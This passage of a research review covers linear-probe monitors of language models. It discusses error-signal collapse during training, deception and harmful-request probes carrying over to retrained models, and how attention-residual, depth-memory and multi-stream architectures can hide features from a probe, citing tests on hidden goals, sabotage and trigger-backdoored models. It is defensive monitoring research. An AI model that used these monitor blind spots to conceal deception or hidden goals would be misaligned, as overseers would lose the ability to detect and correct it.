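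Next-word prediction improved throughout in both models. The 1.4B model even ended with a lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss), 18.4 compared with 20.6. A developer who watches only the loss would therefore not notice the signal disappearing, but rerunning the probe on saved training states would reveal it. Carmichael suggests designing training to preserve such signals, but didn't train a model that way.

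### Is architecture the cause?

The two collapsed sizes are the only Pythia models with 24 layers or 16 heads, so the suite can't show which of the two matters, or whether both are needed. Having more layers or heads doesn't cause collapse by itself, since the models with 32 and 36 layers keep the signal. The learning rate and batch size also vary with model size and could play a role, but the 1B model, which lies between the two collapsed sizes, keeps the signal.

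The statistical evidence is weaker than Carmichael's p-value of 0.036 suggests. That value is 1/28, because the gap between the two collapsed sizes and the other six is the largest for any of the 28 possible pairs. But the two lowest of any eight values would give the same result. It is more surprising that the two lowest have the same number of layers and heads. Only one other pair in the suite matches like this (2.8B and 6.9B), so the two lowest would match by chance in 2 of 28 cases, or 7%. The collapse of the second 1.4B model makes it less likely that the result is an accident of one training run. The seven random seeds behind each figure can't help rule out such an accident, because they vary only the probe.

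In other model families, the number of layers and heads doesn't determine observability on its own. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 entries, yet observability is 0.093 in the Llama model and 0.313 in the Mistral model. Observability falls from 0.286 in Llama 3.2 1B to 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B, but stays between 0.21 and 0.28 in Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B. These families differ in many ways, so comparing them can't identify a cause. The evidence fits a joint effect of architecture and training better than an effect of architecture alone, despite the title of Carmichael's paper.

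A probe can also fail to find a signal that is there. When Carmichael trained the probe for Qwen 2.5 7B on general web text instead of Wikipedia, its score was −0.029. But probes trained on Wikipedia worked on web text across five families, so the information was present and the noisier training text kept the probe from learning it. Too little data can have the same effect. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the signal appeared only once the probe had somewhere between 450 and 600 training tokens per dimension of the vector. With less data, different seeds gave nearly the same value, which was far too low. Carmichael therefore retested the collapsed models with far more data, and they stayed collapsed.

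### What a monitor loses when the signal collapses

A low ρ isn't always a problem, because the model may have moved the information into its output. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of context. The model's top word is right 90% of the time in one and 50% of the time in the other, but the model gives it a probability of 70% in both. A probe that can tell the two apart predicts errors better than the model's confidence does. If further training teaches the model to give probabilities of 90% and 50% instead, the average loss, counting only whether the top word is right, falls from 0.61 to 0.51. The probe then adds nothing, because anyone can read the same information from the output probabilities.

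Both of Carmichael's measures would fall in this example, so they can't distinguish such a transfer from a real loss. The 1.4B model's lower perplexity fits this explanation. The larger Pythia models are evidence against it, since they should predict at least as well as the 1.4B model and still kept the signal.

The practical difference between healthy and collapsed models is also small. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, then measured how many errors the probe flagged that a confidence monitor missed. When both monitors flagged 20% of tokens, the probe alone caught 14.5% of all errors in Mistral 7B and 12.0% in the collapsed Llama 3.1 8B. Random flags also catch some errors that confidence misses. In GPT-2, they would catch 13.0%, compared with 14.9% for the probe. At a 10% flag rate, the probe's advantage over random flags was slightly larger, at 10.8%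 against 8.1%.

On three question sets, the probe alone caught 10.9% to 13.4% of errors in seven of nine combinations of model and task, but Carmichael didn't compute the random baseline for these sets. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57 in three models. The probe detects when a model is likely to mispredict the next token, which is almost unrelated to whether a plausible sentence is true.

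### Losing one feature doesn't mean losing another

Carmichael found that the error signal collapses in Llama 3.1 8B, but other features are easy to read in that model and its instruction-tuned version. The deception probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* separated the classes almost perfectly in the instruction-tuned version on data like their training data, though much less well on new data. Aijaz and colleagues' probe for known facts also did well in Llama 3.1 8B. Whether the error signal collapses in a model therefore doesn't determine whether a deception monitor will work there.

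Training could still plausibly remove a deception signal from some models, because next-word prediction does not directly train a model to keep information about its own dishonesty in a form that a linear probe can read. Nobody has repeated Carmichael's checkpoint measurements for deception.

The confidence control is easier to apply to other probes. It suits probes for known facts, because a model that knows a fact usually also answers with high confidence. For a lie detector, one could control for the probability that the model admits to lying when asked. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests on models with hidden goals, that probability alone did about as well as their six-layer probe.

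### Using an old probe on a retrained model

Developers also keep training a model after its initial training, which could make existing probes useless. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes for harmful requests from four base models, which have learned to predict text but not to act as assistants. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of its base model and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had made by training the base model on 800,000 outputs selected with the help of its reasoning model R1.

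The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmless and harmful requests that use the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos always tested on a type of prompt absent from the probe's training data, and chose the layer using only the training prompts. The table gives the same probe's AUROC on the base model and on each successor, along with the rotation, which is the angle between the difference-of-means directions of the base model and the successor.

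| Base model | AUROC, base | AUROC, distilled | Rotation | AUROC, chat | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The directions rotated substantially, but the probes worked about as well as before. If the noise were equal in every direction, the old probe's d' would be the retrained probe's d' multiplied by the cosine of the rotation angle, as with a probe moved between layers.

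Tsatsos's probes did better than this rule predicts. On the distilled models, the cosines were between 0.82 and 0.86, but the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the d' that a retrained probe reached. Part of the rotation is probably in directions that the probe ignores. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt is longer than average, turned by similar amounts, so the rotation wasn't specific to harmfulness.

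The threshold transferred less well than the ranking, so an old probe needs a new threshold even if its weights still work. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a prompt set that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts.

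Tsatsos's version of Carmichael's confidence control is a classifier that uses only the prompt's text. On XSTest its AUROC was 0.728, well below the probes' scores. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640, compared with 0.669 for the Llama probe and 0.840 for the best probe. So part of what transfers may be a response to alarming language.

These results concern a property of the prompt rather than deception, and they cover only successors that share a base model. Tsatsos cites earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. In that work, detection directions carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. Whether a probe survives a large change from reinforcement learning is also largely untested. The models Tsatsos examined that were trained by reinforcement learning alone had hardly changed from their base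 models.

### When each layer chooses what to read

Everything so far assumes that a model keeps one running sum per token. Some recent models don't. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced the sum with a weighted average, mainly to counter the dilution of early contributions. (Srivastava and Kanan, by contrast, keep the sum and treat its growth as useful.) Write v(0) for the token's embedding and v(i) for the output of the i-th attention or MLP block. The input to block l is then

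a(l) = Σ α(l,i) · v(i)

α(l,i) = exp(q(l) · N(v(i))) / Σ exp(q(l) · N(v(j))),

where the sums run over the embedding and all earlier blocks, N is the normalisation, and q(l) is a vector that block l learns in training. In the plain stream, every v(i) has a weight of 1. Here the weights add up to one, and a late block can give most of its weight to a single early output. The vector q(l) is the same for every input, but the weights still vary between tokens because the outputs do.

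Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory, so large models store sums over groups of consecutive layers. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (Su, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into 8 groups, and that each block can draw on at most 9 vectors, including the embedding. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, released K3's weights in July 2026 (Raschka, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another open-weight model with attention residuals.

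A monitor could read either a(l) or the stored vectors. The input a(l) is the closest counterpart to the residual stream, but a feature can nearly vanish from it and come back. Suppose the stored sum of the second group contains a feature of size 5. A block that gives this group a weight of 0.02 receives the feature at size 0.1. If the next block gives the group a weight of 0.6, it receives the feature at size 3. A layer profile based on a(l) could therefore dip and recover even though no block wrote the feature again. The weights also vary from token to token, which changes the feature's size and adds noise to a linear probe's score.

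The stored vectors are safer to read because later blocks can't dilute or erase them once a group is complete. Within a group, however, the model still adds outputs together, and a group in K3 spans about 12 layers. A linear probe that reads all 9 vectors in K3 has 64,512 inputs, compared with 7,168 for a single vector, which increases the risk of overfitting. Reading only the last mixture could miss a lot. In a small model with 8 groups, Su found that the final read spread its weight over the equivalent of only 3.6 of the 9 vectors.

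Attention residuals also change how steering works. In a plain stream, a vector added at one layer stays in the sum that all later layers receive. With attention residuals, a vector added to a(l) directly affects only block l and reaches later blocks only through that block's output. Affecting later blocks directly requires adding the vector to a stored output, and each later block then gives it a different weight.

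Hollinsworth and colleagues' sabotage tests included Kimi K3, which uses attention residuals. Their best probe caught most of the side-task steps in that model, so probes can work with this design. We don't know whether attention residuals make detection easier or harder. Finding out would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model that combines layer outputs in a plain sum.

In *Depth Memory*, González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026) propose a design that could mislead a monitor more easily. It keeps the ordinary residual stream x but adds a separate memory M, a matrix that stores earlier outputs in compressed form. Each block receives x + M · q, where q selects what to retrieve. The vector x looks like the stream in a standard transformer, so existing tools would run on it without error. But a probe on x alone would miss anything the next block gets from the memory.

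### When a model keeps several streams

Hyper-connections give each token several residual streams, usually four. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, write the update in a form equivalent to

X(l+1) = A · X(l) + b · f(c · X(l)).

X is a matrix with one stream per row. The weights in c combine the streams into one input for the layer's computation f, the weights in b distribute the result over the streams, and the matrix A mixes the streams with each other. In the version called manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), the entries of A are nonnegative, and each row and column sums to approximately one.

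Mixing doesn't change the sum of all the streams, because the columns add up to one. The sum therefore behaves much like an ordinary residual stream, to which each layer adds a multiple of its output, and it would be a natural place for a first probe. But a feature stored as +v in one stream and −v in another cancels in the sum. Mixing can also shrink such differences. If two streams each keep 90% of their own content and take 10% from the other, the difference between them falls by a fifth per layer, to 11% of its original size after ten layers. A monitor that reads every stream separately would avoid the cancellation, but with four streams its input is four times as long.

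In practice, a model with several streams may rely mostly on one. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, examined small language models with four streams. After the early layers, a single stream supplied most of each layer's input, received most of its output and grew to a much larger norm. They also trained crosscoders across the four streams and assigned each feature to the stream where its direction was longest. From layer 4 onwards, most features belonged to the dominant stream, but in the earliest layers a different stream had the most. Anyone building a monitor that reads only one stream would have to choose the right stream for its layer.

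The cause seems to be that all streams start as identical copies. If one gains a small early advantage, layers read it more and write to it more, which increases the advantage. When Alimaskina and colleagues scaled the copies slightly differently at the start and let the model learn the scales, the norms became more even and prediction usually improved. They also found that mixing hardly mattered after the early layers. With mixing switched off in five of every six layers, the medium model's perplexity fell from 26.2 to 25.9.

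Peng and colleagues' results suggest that one stream doesn't always dominate. In a 781-million-parameter model, they set two of the four streams to zero at one layer, then restored one of them and measured how much of the damage to the output was undone. On average, restoring any single stream undid between 58% and 84% of the damage, so the streams hold much of the same information. But they aren't interchangeable. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 only 67%, even though their representations are similar.

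The model is weak, since it passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. The measurements also concern next-word prediction in general, and a stream that contributes little to the next word might still carry a hidden goal.

Neither group tested a probe for deception or any other safety-relevant feature. *Ablate and Rescue* shows that researchers can intervene on individual streams, but *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) reports no known earlier work on whether steering vectors and similar interventions remain valid with several streams. Before relying on a monitor in such a model, researchers would have to compare probes on the sum of the streams, on each stream and on all streams together.
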